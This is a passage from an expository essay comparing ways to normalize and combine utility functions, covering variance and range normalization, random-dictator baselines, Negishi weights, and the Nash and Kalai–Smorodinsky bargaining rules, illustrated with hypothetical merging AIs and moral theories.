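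The top-heavy and bottom-heavy theories are mirror images, so a neutral rule should presumably give them the same scale. Equalising the gap between best and average makes the top-heavy range nine times as large as the bottom-heavy one, and equalising the gap between average and worst does the opposite. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject both rules for this reason. Range normalization treats the mirror images alike, but it gives the bipolar theory as large a range as the outlier theory. Under such a rule, a 1% credence in an absolutist theory could be enough to rule out a lie that would save millions.

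The remaining three rules all give the bipolar theory the smallest range, but they differ in how much smaller they make it. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord have no clear intuition about which of the three is right, and they acknowledge that other examples might support other rules.

Variance normalization can let an improbable theory settle a decision. Take a theory on which one option in 10,000 is good and the rest are equally bad. On a 0–1 scale its standard deviation is about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for a bipolar theory that divides the same options evenly. Variance normalization therefore makes the narrow theory's range fifty times as large as the bipolar theory's. When the two disagree about whether to choose that one option, a 2% credence in the narrow theory outweighs a 98% credence in the bipolar one. A defender can reply that such decisions are rare, and that a theory with few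 concerns needs a large influence when they come up if it is to have equal influence overall. That seems a fair reading of equal say, but it means the rule only limits how often an improbable theory settles a decision.

### Influence as distance from indifference

The first proof starts from a theory on which all options are equally good. Such a theory can't affect any decision. Multiplying another theory's values by 0.1, then 0.01, and so on brings it closer to this indifferent theory and reduces its influence. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore propose measuring a theory's influence by its distance from the indifferent theory, so that theories have equal influence when they are equally far from it.

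With two options, we can plot each theory as a point whose horizontal position is the value of the first option and whose vertical position is the value of the second. The diagonal line, where the two values are equal, contains every version of the indifferent theory. Theories at (−4, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 1) lie about 3.54, 0.71 and 2.12 from the diagonal. To give the theories equal say, we rescale them until these distances are equal.

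With *n* options, a theory becomes a point in *n*-dimensional space, with values *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, and indifference is still a straight line. The shortest path to that line meets it at a right angle, at the point where every value equals the mean *m*. The length of the path is

√((*u*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*u*ₙ − *m*)²).

This distance is the standard deviation times √*n*. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord leave out the √*n*. In the two-option case the standard deviations are 2.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and each distance is √2 times as large. Since *n* is the same for every theory, the omission does not affect the conclusion that equal distances require equal variances.

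The proof so far assumes Euclidean (straight-line) distance. City-block distance instead adds up the changes in each value. The nearest indifferent point is then the one where every value equals the median, and the distance to it is *n* times the mean absolute deviation from the median. Maximum distance counts only the largest change, so the nearest indifferent point has every value halfway between the best and worst, and the distance to it is half the range. The same proof therefore supports three different rules, one for each distance. In the six-outcome example, *k* is 1.65 with Euclidean distance, 3 with city-block distance and 1 with maximum distance. Outcome 4 wins under the first two and outcome 1 under the third.

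How much influence a theory gains by distinguishing more options from the rest depends on which of these distances we use. Suppose that one theory raises a single option out of six by 1 unit and another raises three options by 1 unit each. By city-block distance, the second theory has three times as much influence as the first. By Euclidean distance it has about a third more, and by maximum distance it has the same amount. The idea of equal influence doesn't determine which of these answers is right. When there are only two options, all three distances lead to the same scale.

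Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that Euclidean distance is not obviously the correct one. An infinite family of distances runs from city-block to maximum, and each gives its own rule. They favour Euclidean distance partly because it is the only member of the family that treats all directions in the space alike. It isn't clear why this matters for influence, since the axes stand for particular options and a direction between two axes stands for a mixture of them. A neutral measure should not change when someone relabels the options, but the city-block, Euclidean and maximum distances all meet that condition. The proof does rule out using the gap between best and average, or between average and worst, as the measure, because a theory and its mirror image always lie equally far from indifference.

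*Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) derives a distance between preferences from two conditions. First, if Betty gradually persuades Alice to adopt her preferences, and Alice takes the shortest path to them, Alice should never abandon a view about two gambles that they shared from the start. Second, relabelling the options should not change any distances. With four or more options, only one Riemannian metric (a smooth kind of distance) satisfies both conditions, apart from the choice of unit. It is the distance along the surface of an ordinary sphere, which seems at first to be independent support for Euclidean distance. To place preferences on that sphere, the paper uses the version of each utility function whose values sum to 0 and whose squared values sum to 1, which is variance normalization with a different unit.

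Yet they warn that the theorem "conveys no message for interpersonal comparison of utilities". In their own example, one agent's number rises by 0.71 when candidate 2 replaces candidate 1, while another's falls by 0.35, and they deny that the gain is larger than the loss in any meaningful sense. Their distance measures how much two sets of preferences differ in direction, and the sphere doesn't include total indifference, which is the starting point for measuring an agent's say. The theorem also doesn't rule out city-block or maximum distance, since neither is Riemannian, so it gives little help to someone who doubts that influence is Euclidean.

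### Influence as the chance of being decisive

The second proof uses voting power, the probability that one person's vote decides an election when we know nothing about how the others will vote. In the standard model, which *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem* (2012) describes, each person votes yes or no with equal probability, independently of the others. With a million voters, each has about a one in 1,250 chance of deciding the outcome. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (2019) extends the idea to committees that choose among several options, by averaging over every possible combination of the members' rankings.

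Moral theories come with credences instead of single votes, so Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord ask what happens when a person's credence in one theory rises by a tiny amount. Before the rise, the weighted sum of the theories already ranks the options, but we do not know how. Suppose that X's total minus Y's is equally likely to be any amount between −10 and 10. We then add a theory with a weight of 1%, on which X is better than Y by 2. The ranking changes only if the existing sum favours Y by less than about 0.02, which has a probability of one in a thousand. If X were better by 4, the probability would be two in a thousand.

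A theory's chance of reversing the ranking of two options is thus proportional to the gap it puts between them. For a tiny change in credence, we can ignore near-ties among three or more options because they are much rarer than near-ties between two. If we add up the chances over all pairs, a theory's total chance of being decisive is proportional to its mean absolute difference. Someone who wants every theory to have the same chance of being decisive should therefore equalise the theories' mean absolute differences.

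But a theory gains more from some victories than from others. Utilitarianism implies that little depends on whether someone gets a pinprick and a great deal depends on whether a million people die. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore prefer to equalise each theory's expected gain, which is its chance of being decisive multiplied by the improvement according to that theory. In the example above, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 doubles both the chance and the improvement, so the expected gain rises fourfold, from 0.002 to 0.008. Over all pairs, a theory's expected gain is proportional to its average squared gap, which is twice its variance.

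The two versions give different scales for A and B. The six outcomes form 15 pairs. A has a gap of 1 in nine of them and no preference in the rest, so its gaps and their squares both add up to 9. B has four gaps of 0.3, four of 0.7 and one of 1, which add up to 5, and their squares add up to 3.32. We must multiply B's utilities by 9/5, or 1.8, to equalize the chances of being decisive, and by √(9/3.32), or 1.65 as before, to equalize the expected gains. The square root appears because rescaling B's utilities changes both its influence on the sum and the units in which we measure its gains.

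That last step tacitly assumes a common unit for comparing two theories' expected gains, which the proof was supposed to supply. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord therefore require that we measure the gains on the same scale we use to choose between options. They prove that only variance normalization then gives every theory the same expected gain. If we instead measured gains on the original 0–1 scale and adjusted only B's influence on the sum, equal gains would require a multiplier of about 2.71. The proof derives the unit instead of assuming it, so it isn't circular. But it equalises gains measured in standard deviations, and someone who doubts that a standard deviation is worth the same to A as to B has no particular reason to want those gains to be equal.

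The theorem also needs several assumptions about what the person does not know. Three of them express ignorance:

- Swapping the labels of the options does not change the probabilities of the existing sum's possible values.
- Those probabilities rule out practically no pattern of values in advance.
- Whether an option appears in a decision is independent of which other options appear.

Two further technical conditions are that the probabilities vary smoothly, so that exact ties have zero probability, and that the average effect over all decisions is finite.

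*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) calls these ignorance assumptions relatively strong. The most important is the condition about labels, which makes a close contest equally likely between any two options. Without it, the proof would give extra weight to gaps between options likely to be in close contest. Such ignorance is a standard starting point for designing a voting system, when nobody knows what future voters will want, but two AIs that have examined each other's goals know more. A and B know that the only real contest is between outcomes 1 and 4. If we count only that pair, A's gap is 1 and B's is 0.7, so equal say requires multiplying B's utilities by 10/7, which makes the two outcomes tie. Variance normalization breaks the tie in B's favour because of how B compares outcomes that nobody expects to choose.

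Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord conclude that variance normalization is the best of the statistical methods because it is the only one that both proofs support. But each proof leads to variance only in the version they consider most natural, so the agreement is weaker support than it seems. The second proof still deserves more weight, because it derives the squares from two facts, that a wider gap is more likely to be decisive and that it matters more when it is, whereas the first gets them by choosing Euclidean distance. MacAskill and colleagues also find the second more compelling.

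### Whether theories or agents can have a claim to equal say

Sepielli objected to the whole approach on the grounds that nobody can treat a theory unfairly. Someone who complains that we are unfair to Kantianism might mean that our credence in it is too low, but it is no injustice to Kantianism when a decision goes against it. The approach may also misrepresent how much is at stake.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They reply that it can still guide the choice of scale if we deliberately depart from the true comparisons, or if there are none. If there are none, MacAskill and colleagues argue, it makes no sense to say that the stakes are generally higher on one theory than on another, so giving theories equal say cannot misrepresent the stakes.

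If there are no true comparisons between theories, giving them equal variance isn't inaccurate, but neither is any other scale, so this doesn't establish that equal variance gives them equal influence. The remaining reason to use it is to be neutral between theories, and neutrality may not require a normalized sum. In *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt compare a normalized sum with a method that treats the theories as parties to a negotiation, and leave open which is better.

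Another problem, which Gustafsson raises in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, is that variance normalization, like other methods that avoid comparing theories, can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory the person finds at all credible. A merged agent could avoid this by fixing one weighted sum of the parties' utilities at the outset and using it to plan all its choices. If the parties share the same beliefs, a plan that maximises this sum cannot be worse for all of them than another available plan.

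Sepielli's objection is much weaker when the parties are people or AIs, which have their own interests and can refuse to merge or lie about their utilities. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) argues for normalizing on grounds of fairness between voters. Adding up utilities without normalizing them favours whoever reports the largest numbers. Giving each voter a total utility of 1 to spread over the options is like giving each of them one vote.

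This argument supports some normalization, but not variance normalization in particular. If A and B each spread one point over the six outcomes in proportion to their original utilities, A gives a third of a point to each of outcomes 1, 2 and 3. B gives about 0.45 to outcome 4 and 0.14 to each of the four outcomes it values at 0.3. Outcome 1 then gets about 0.47 points in total and outcome 4 about 0.45, so this way of giving the agents equal say favours A, while variance normalization favours B.

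It is also unclear what the agents are entitled to equal amounts of. *Treating Broome Fairly* discusses the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness concerns people's claims to a good. On this view, a distribution is perfectly fair if people with equal claims get equal amounts, even if they all get nothing. Equal say is then fair to merging AIs only if influence is the good they have claims to and those claims are equal. An AI that brought most of the resources might deny that the claims are equal. Either AI might deny that influence is the relevant good, because influence matters to it only as a means to better outcomes.

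Equal influence may be worth the same to both agents when averaged over all the decisions they might have faced, but a merger happens once, between agents that already know what they want. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* rejects variance normalization as a basis for compromise partly because it can make one party expect to lose by cooperating. In the six-outcome example, suppose that A and B would otherwise fight, each with an even chance of winning, and that the winner would impose its favourite outcome. A would expect a utility of 0.5 from the fight and B 0.65. Variance normalization selects outcome 4, which gives A its worst possible result, so A would do better to fight. Range normalization selects outcome 1, which gives B only 0.3, less than it would expect from fighting.

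## Measuring utility by the gain over a baseline

Variance normalization lets every gap between options affect the scale. A simpler family of rules uses one gap per agent, the gain from some baseline to the agent's own best outcome, and sets that gain to 1. If *u* is the agent's utility function, max its highest value and *b* its expected utility at the baseline, the rescaled utility of outcome x is

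(*u*(x) − *b*) / (max − *b*).

Armstrong later described most of these rules, and a few others, as prices. An agent's price for a swap from one situation to another is the most utility it would give up to make the swap, which is the difference between its expected utilities in the two situations. We divide all the agent's utilities by that price. Range normalization uses the price of taking control from a nemesis, an imaginary agent with exactly opposite preferences that would otherwise choose the worst outcome. The table shows the prices in the six-outcome example, where outcome 4 beats outcome 1 if A's price is more than 10/7 times B's.

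| Rule | The agent pays to replace | with | A's price | B's price | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | its nemesis's choice | its own choice | 1 | 1 | Outcome 1 |
| Mean-max | a random choice | its own choice | 0.5 | 0.63 | Outcome 1 |
| Min-mean | its nemesis's choice | a random choice | 0.5 | 0.37 | Outcome 1 |
| Mean absolute difference | the worse of two random options | the better one | 0.6 | 0.33 | Outcome 4 |
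| Random dictator | the choice of an agent picked at random | its own choice | 0.5 | 0.35 | Tie |

Variance normalization doesn't seem to fit. The gain over a baseline is a difference between two expected utilities, which average the agent's unsquared utilities, while variance averages squared deviations from the mean.

Describing each rule by the swap it treats as equally valuable to everyone makes the rule's assumption clear, but doesn't justify the choice of swap. It also shows that agents have an incentive to lie, because an agent that understates how much it values the swap gets a larger scale. Armstrong regards that problem as unavoidable in bargaining.

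### A random choice as the baseline

Armstrong likes the mean-max rule ("best minus average" in the earlier list) because it gives each utility function an equal chance to move the outcome from what a random policy would produce towards its own optimum. Armstrong sees little meaning in min-mean, which measures the gap between the worst outcome and a random policy. Both rules treat a theory and its mirror image differently.

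In *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019), Armstrong raises a different problem, that nobody has defined a random policy. Suppose a machine starts one project when an AI types A, starts another when it types B′, and otherwise does nothing. If a random policy types random characters, the first project is more likely to start than the second because its command is shorter. If it picks randomly among results, the two are equally likely. Or suppose one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none. A random policy might take the first option half the time, or twenty times out of 21. Duplicate options and infinite sets of options cause similar problems.

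Armstrong's more basic complaint is that a random policy includes options that no party would consider sensible. Suppose the six-outcome example had three more outcomes, each worth 0 to A and 0.9 to B. A is indifferent between these and outcome 4, and B prefers outcome 4, so no reasonable compromise would select them. But adding them lowers A's average and raises B's, which shrinks B's gain over a random choice relative to A's. The mean-max rule then selects outcome 4 instead of outcome 1.

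### A random dictator as the baseline

To fix this, Armstrong replaces the random policy with a random dictator, a lottery that picks one of the agents and follows its favourite policy. A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* had already suggested averaging over the theories' preferred policies instead of all possible ones. The lottery never chooses an option that everyone rejects, and it doesn't depend on how anyone labels or counts the options.

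Economists have studied random dictatorship as a decision procedure since the late 1960s. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* defends it as fair because everyone has a chance of getting their way, and because agents who use it repeatedly will in effect take turns. Armstrong uses it only to set the scale. The merged agent then maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities, and may choose something no dictator would have chosen.

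For A and B, the lottery gives outcome 1 or outcome 4 with equal probability. A's expected utility is 0.5 and B's is 0.65, so their gains from getting their own way are 0.5 and 0.35. Dividing each agent's utilities by its gain gives outcome 1 a total of 1/0.5 + 0.3/0.35, or about 2.86. Outcome 4 has a total of 0 + 1/0.35, which is also about 2.86.

A's favourite, *a*, and B's favourite, *b*, always tie when the lottery gives them equal weights. A's gain from *a* over the lottery is then half of A(*a*) − A(*b*). This gain is rescaled to 1, so moving from *b* to *a* raises A's rescaled utility by exactly 2. By the same reasoning, it lowers B's by 2, so the totals are equal.

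On a plot of the two agents' utilities, the rule therefore selects the option furthest above the straight line between their favourites. An outcome worth 0.6 to A and 0.7 to B would score 3.2 and win. If no option lies above the line, the favourites tie. This happens with the paperclip and thumbtack AIs when their weights are equal, because every division of the metal lies on the line.

In *Let's agree that all dictatorships are equally bad*, Segal (2000) reached a similar scale by treating such a tie as an axiom. Segal considers how to divide a stock of goods and assumes everyone agrees that giving all of it to one person is as bad as giving all of it to another. With some further axioms, the best policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities, where each person's weight is the inverse of the most utility they could get from the stock. Each person's utility is therefore measured as a fraction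 of their gain from having nothing to having everything. If each person cares only about their own share, this gives the same relative scales as an equally weighted random dictator, since any other dictator would leave them with nothing.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* provides another argument for the same scale when there are two agents. Its baseline is each agent's worst Pareto-efficient outcome. With two agents, that is the other agent's favourite (or, if the other has several, the one this agent likes best), so the range over efficient outcomes is twice the gain over an equally weighted random dictator. The paper derives its scale from six axioms that apply to two or more agents. Under the axiom most important for fixing the scale, removing an option should not change the differences in social value between the remaining options if each agent's best outcome and worst efficient outcome stay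 the same. Two AIs that accept the axioms would therefore have a reason to use this scale that doesn't depend on imagining a lottery.

Random dictatorship is often criticised because it never picks an option that is everybody's second choice. Maximising the rescaled sum can pick such an option. Suppose each of *n* equally weighted agents has a different favourite, which it values at 1, and values a shared second choice at 1/2 and every other option at 0. Every agent has the same gain over the lottery, so the scales are equal. Each favourite then scores 1 and the shared second choice scores *n*/2, so the second choice wins if there are more than two agents.

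However, the baseline does not guarantee each agent at least what it would expect from the lottery. An outcome worth 0.95 to A and 0.4 to B lies just above the line and beats both favourites, but B would expect 0.65 from either the lottery or an evenly matched fight. Rules that measure gains over the disagreement point (the utilities the agents receive if they fail to agree) can be designed to prevent this.

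An agent may also gain by misrepresenting its preferences, even though honesty would be its best policy in the lottery alone. One commenter worried that agents might name a slightly worse outcome as their favourite to hurt the others. Suppose another outcome is worth 0.95 to A and nothing to B, and A names it as its favourite to threaten B. A loses little in the lottery, but B's baseline falls from 0.65 to 0.5. B's gain rises to 0.5, so B's utilities get less weight. Outcome 1, A's real favourite, now beats outcome 4 by about 2.5 to 2 instead of tying with it.

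The formula divides by zero for an agent that has nothing to gain, which makes that agent's scale infinite. Armstrong finds this tolerable because if the lottery is already ideal for an agent, every other agent's favourite must be ideal for that agent too. The merged agent can then satisfy that agent completely and use the others' utilities to choose among the remaining options.

### Why the rule counts some utilities twice

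The known defect of the random dictator rule is that it counts the weights twice when they are unequal. If one of two agents has a weight of 0.9, the lottery follows its favourite policy 90% of the time. That agent has little left to gain over the lottery, so the rule scales its utility up by a large factor. The merged agent then multiplies the scaled utility by 0.9.

If each agent's utility runs from 0 at the other's favourite to 1 at its own, the stronger agent has a baseline of 0.9 and a gain of 0.1, while the weaker has a gain of 0.9. Dividing each agent's weight by its gain gives weights of 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9, a ratio of 81:1 instead of 9:1. With two agents, the rule always squares the ratio of the weights, so the 60–40 split between the paperclip and thumbtack AIs becomes about 69–31.

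This double counting can eliminate compromises. Suppose two agents' utilities are scaled so that each agent's own favourite is worth 1 to it and the other's favourite is worth 0, and a compromise is worth 0.65 to both. With true weights of 60–40, the compromise scores 0.65 and the stronger agent's favourite scores only 0.6. Double counting raises the favourite's score to 0.69, so it wins.

Agents with similar utilities also benefit from a random-dictator baseline. If nine out of ten equally weighted agents want one thing and the tenth wants another, the nine have a combined weight 81 times the tenth's. *Quantifying Inefficiency* instead uses each agent's range over efficient outcomes, which keeps the ratio at 9 to 1 because the range doesn't depend on how many agents share a view. The two rules are interchangeable only for two equally weighted agents. The ten-agent example is a reason against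 using the random dictator as the baseline.

Armstrong considered using the square roots of the weights, which would cancel the squaring when there are two agents, but found that the obvious fixes were discontinuous. For example, if two agents have identical goals and weights of 0.45 each, the square roots of their weights add up to 1.34, but the square root for a single agent with a weight of 0.9 is 0.95. Treating two nearly identical agents as one would therefore change the result abruptly. Armstrong was unsure how much the double counting mattered. It looks serious for AIs merging in proportion to their strength, since it changes the proportion they agreed on.

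Another proposal in the comments on Armstrong's earlier post used what the merged agent actually does as the baseline. Its proposer hoped this would shift influence from agents who did well to those who did badly, but later noticed a sign error. An agent that does well has less left to gain, so its utility is scaled up and it gets more influence, which reinforces its existing advantage.

### Equating the value of a dollar

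The same commenter suggested making one extra dollar worth the same to every theory. This avoids basing decisions on situations that will never arise, such as control by a nemesis. The reply was that the value of a dollar depends only on how a utility function behaves close to the present situation, so two very similar functions could get very different scales. The commenter answered that most real decisions involve small changes, and that when returns diminish, the value of a dollar now limits how much a large sum can be worth.

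A theory that places little value on money gets an enormous scale under this rule. The commenter proposed replacing the dollar with a broad basket of resources, such as a sliver of everything a person owns, and hoped that a theory with no use for resources would not require any. But it might require something else. On a theory that only forbids lying, a sliver of one's possessions has almost no value, so the theory would still get an enormous scale and would decide every question about whether to lie.

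The proposer raised a problem with diminishing returns. Suppose a theory's value rises with the logarithm of the money spent on it. The less money it receives, the more value each extra dollar adds, so equating the value of a dollar across theories shrinks that theory's scale. The merged agent then spends even less on it, and in the limit spends nothing.

The arithmetic supports this only when the weights are unequal. With logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth 1/*w* to someone who has *w* dollars, so the rule multiplies their utility by *w*. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes the same result for lifetime wealth. If two such agents have equal weights and hold 90 and 10 dollars, the merged agent maximises 90 log *x* + 10 log *y*, where *x* + *y* = 100. The best division is still 90 and 10, so neither agent loses anything.

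If each agent now has 50 dollars and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the best division is 60–40. If we measure the value of a dollar again at each new division, the best division moves to 69–31, then to 77–23. After ten rounds, the second agent has less than 2 dollars. The merged agent could avoid this by fixing the scale once, at the original holdings, but an agent that started with little would then permanently have a small scale.

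Economists call the equal-dollar scale Negishi weights, after a theorem Takashi Negishi proved in 1960. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) describes a competitive market as maximising a weighted sum of utilities on the principle of "one dollar one vote". Several climate models use these weights, partly because their builders considered transfers from rich regions to poor ones politically unrealistic and did not want the models to recommend them. Critics object that the weights make welfare count for more in rich countries.

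Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, compared Negishi weights with equal weights for everyone's utility in one such model, RICE. Equal weights raised the best uniform carbon price for 2025 by about 15%. When prices could differ between regions, equal weights reduced total emissions by 21%. Most of the increase in the uniform price came from Africa, which has the highest climate damages and fastest population growth in the model but receives little Negishi weight because it is poor. In theory, equal weights could have had the opposite effect, depending on whether poorer regions want higher carbon prices than richer ones.

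In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) also scale utilities so that a small amount of resources counts equally for everyone, but they do this at a fixed poverty line instead of at each person's present holdings. If everyone has diminishing returns, an extra dollar is worth more to anybody below the line than to anybody above it. Maximizing the sum of utilities then brings everyone up to the line if there are enough resources, and otherwise leaves nobody above it. Because the scale does not depend on what people currently have, being poor does not reduce a person's weight in the sum.

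Two AIs could use a baseline in the same way, but they would have to agree on where to set it. Suppose both have diminishing returns and care only about their own resources. If they set the baseline at half the combined total, equal weights give each of them half. If they set it lower, each gets at least the baseline amount, and more of the surplus goes to the AI whose returns diminish more slowly.

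## Bargaining rules that need no common scale

All the rules so far choose a common scale before choosing an outcome. Two rivals could instead agree on an outcome directly, using a rule that gives the same answer whatever scale each utility is measured on. The mathematician John Nash found such a rule in 1950, and it is still the standard model of two-party negotiation.

### Nash's four axioms and the product rule

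Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. They are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. They can also agree on a lottery, so any chance mixture of two possible agreements is itself a possible agreement. If they fail to agree, they end up at the disagreement point. Nash puts four conditions on the agreement they should reach:

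- **Efficiency.** No other available agreement is better for both.
- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying one person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the agreement. (Nash builds this condition into the set-up instead of listing it with the others.)
- **Symmetry.** If some choice of scales makes the two people's positions interchangeable, they gain equally on those scales.
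- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If they would choose an agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

The last condition shares its name with one of Arrow's but is a different requirement. Nash's applies when options are removed and preferences stay the same, whereas Arrow's applies when preferences change over a fixed set of options.

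Only one rule satisfies all four conditions. Among the agreements that leave neither agent worse off than at the disagreement point, it picks the one with the largest product of gains,

(A(x) − *a*) × (B(x) − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the agents' utilities at the disagreement point. Doubling B's utilities doubles B's gain from every agreement. That doubles every product, so the same agreement still comes first. Adding a constant to B's utilities raises B(x) and *b* equally and cancels out.

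In the six-outcome example, suppose both agents get 0 if talks fail. The efficient agreements are outcome 1, outcome 4 and the lotteries between them. If outcome 1 has probability *p*, A's expected utility is *p* and B's is 0.3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 − 0.7*p*. The product *p*(1 − 0.7*p*) is largest when *p* is 1/1.4, so the agents agree on a lottery with about a 71% chance of outcome 1 and a 29% chance of outcome 4. This gives A an expected utility of 0.71 and B 0.50, and their product is about 0.36. Outcome 1 for certain has a product of only 0.30, and outcome 4 has a product of 0 because A gains nothing.

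Nash's proof starts by choosing scales on which both agents gain exactly 1 from the agreement with the largest product. For A and B, this means dividing A's utilities by 0.71 and B's by 0.50. Outcome 1 is then worth 1.4 to A and 0.6 to B, and outcome 4 is worth 0 and 2. Both pairs add up to 2. No available agreement can have a higher total, because mixing a little of it into the one with the largest product would give a product above 1. The proof then adds imaginary agreements to the real ones to form a larger, symmetric set that still has no total above 2. In this set, efficiency and symmetry require choosing the agreement worth 1 to each agent. That agreement is still available when the imaginary ones are removed, so by the fourth condition it is still the choice.

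### The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule by replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Both rules satisfy the other three axioms, efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance (Rachmilevitch, *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*). Monotonicity requires that B not end up worse off when new options leave the most that A can get unchanged and, at every level of utility for A, let B have at least as much as before.

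Nash's rule can leave an agent worse off when a new option only expands what that agent could get. Suppose two agents get 0 without a deal and can choose among lotteries over three outcomes, whose utilities to the first and second agent are (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1). Nash's rule picks the middle outcome. If an outcome worth (1, 0.7) becomes available, the rule switches to it, and the second agent's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.7.

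The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule first finds the most each agent could gain without pushing the other below the disagreement point. It then gives each agent the same fraction of its maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. A fraction of a gain has no unit, so rescaling either agent's utilities doesn't change the result. A and B could each gain at most 1, so the rule sets *p* equal to 1 − 0.7*p*. This gives a 59% chance of outcome 1 and a 41% chance of outcome 4, and each agent expects 0.59.

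This rule measures utility much as the baseline rules do, but it equalises the rescaled gains instead of adding them. Adding them would select outcome 1 with certainty.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule satisfies monotonicity, but it lets options that nobody chooses affect the result. Suppose A and B discover that they cannot make outcome 1 more than 75% likely. Both of the lotteries above are still available, and Nash's rule still picks 71%. But A can now gain at most 0.75, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule lowers the chance of outcome 1 from 59% to 49%. Luce and Raiffa suggested in 1957 that such a change may be reasonable, because the most a party can hope for affects its "levels of aspiration". Two AIs that disagreed about this would first have to agree on a rule, and each could work out in advance which rule favoured it.

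### The scale that a bargain implies

Nash's proof also shows how his rule relates to a weighted sum. On the scales that make each agent's gain 1, the chosen agreement has the highest total as well as the highest product. It therefore maximises

A(x)/*g* + B(x)/*h*,

where *g* and *h* are the gains that A and B make from that very agreement. The rule produces a scale instead of assuming one, and we can read it as a choice of unit in which each agent's unit is its own gain from the deal.

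Nash's barter example illustrates this scale. Bill and Jack own nine goods between them and have no money, and each values a collection of goods at the sum of their separate values to him. The trade that maximizes the product of their gains gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. The table divides Bill's utilities by 12 and Jack's by 5.

| Good | First owner | Bill's utility | Jack's utility | Bill's, divided by 12 | Jack's, divided by 5 | Final owner |
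|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.17 | **0.80** | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | **0.40** | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 0.17 | **0.20** | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | **0.40** | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 1 | **0.33** | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | **0.83** | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | **0.33** | 0.20 | Bill |
| Knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | **0.50** | 0.40 | Bill |
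| Hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | **0.40** | Jack |

Every good goes to the person with the higher rescaled number. An agent that maximised the sum of the original numbers would leave the ball with Bill and be indifferent about the whip, the bat and the hat. If it summed the numbers on the implied scale instead, it would make exactly Nash's trade.

Bill and Jack cannot use this scale to find their bargain, though, because they must solve the bargain to learn what each gains. They also have to know the disagreement point, so the dispute about scale becomes a dispute about what would happen if talks failed. If B could get 0.5 without a deal while A still got 0, the product for A and B would be *p*(0.5 − 0.7*p*), and the chance of outcome 1 would fall from 71% to 36%.

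What two AIs would each get without an agreement is at least partly a question of fact, but each may be able to change the answer. An AI that can credibly threaten a more destructive fight lowers its rival's disagreement utility and may get better terms. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats. If the fight would instead be even and destroy nothing, it would be worth as much to A and B as a lottery with equal chances of outcomes 1 and 4. No agreement would be better for both than that lottery, so they would have nothing to bargain over.

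### Why one fixed sum can miss the agreed point

The implied scale was enough to reproduce Bill and Jack's trade, but it isn't enough to reproduce the Kalai–Smorodinsky lottery for A and B. Dividing their utilities by 0.71 and 0.50 is the same as setting *k* to 10/7, the value at which outcomes 1 and 4 have the same total. Every lottery between those two outcomes also has that total, so a merged agent that maximised the sum could just as well choose outcome 4 for certain, which gives A nothing. The smallest error in *k* would make it choose one of the two outcomes for certain.

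The difference comes from the shape of the Pareto frontier, the set of efficient agreements on a plot of the two agents' utilities. Points with the same total utility lie on a straight line. The highest such line that reaches the frontier touches it at one point if the frontier curves there, but it can lie along a whole stretch if the frontier is straight. Maximizing the sum then doesn't single out one point on that stretch.

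Dai's paperclip and staple AIs, each of which values only holding at least 60% of the universe, are an extreme case. An equal division would leave both below 60%, and a destructive war could leave both with nothing. Suppose a merged AI would have a 95% chance of succeeding if it pursued paperclips and a 90% chance if it pursued staples. If it maximized the equally weighted sum of the two AIs' utilities, the paperclip AI would get everything, but multiplying the staple AI's utility by 1.1 would give everything to the staple AI instead. In either case, the AI that gets nothing has no reason to merge.

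Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select a fair coin toss here if each AI gets 0 without a deal. This follows from the axioms the two rules share. Dividing the paperclip AI's utilities by 0.95 and the staple AI's by 0.90 makes their positions interchangeable, so symmetry requires equal gains on that scale. The coin toss gives the paperclip AI a 47.5% chance of success and the staple AI a 45% chance.

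Dai concluded from this case that two AIs, each rational by the standards of decision theory, might refuse to merge into another rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one. If so, we should not expect AIs to obey the standard theory, which Dai suspected was a theory of individuals that fits groups badly.

### Drawing the weights by lot

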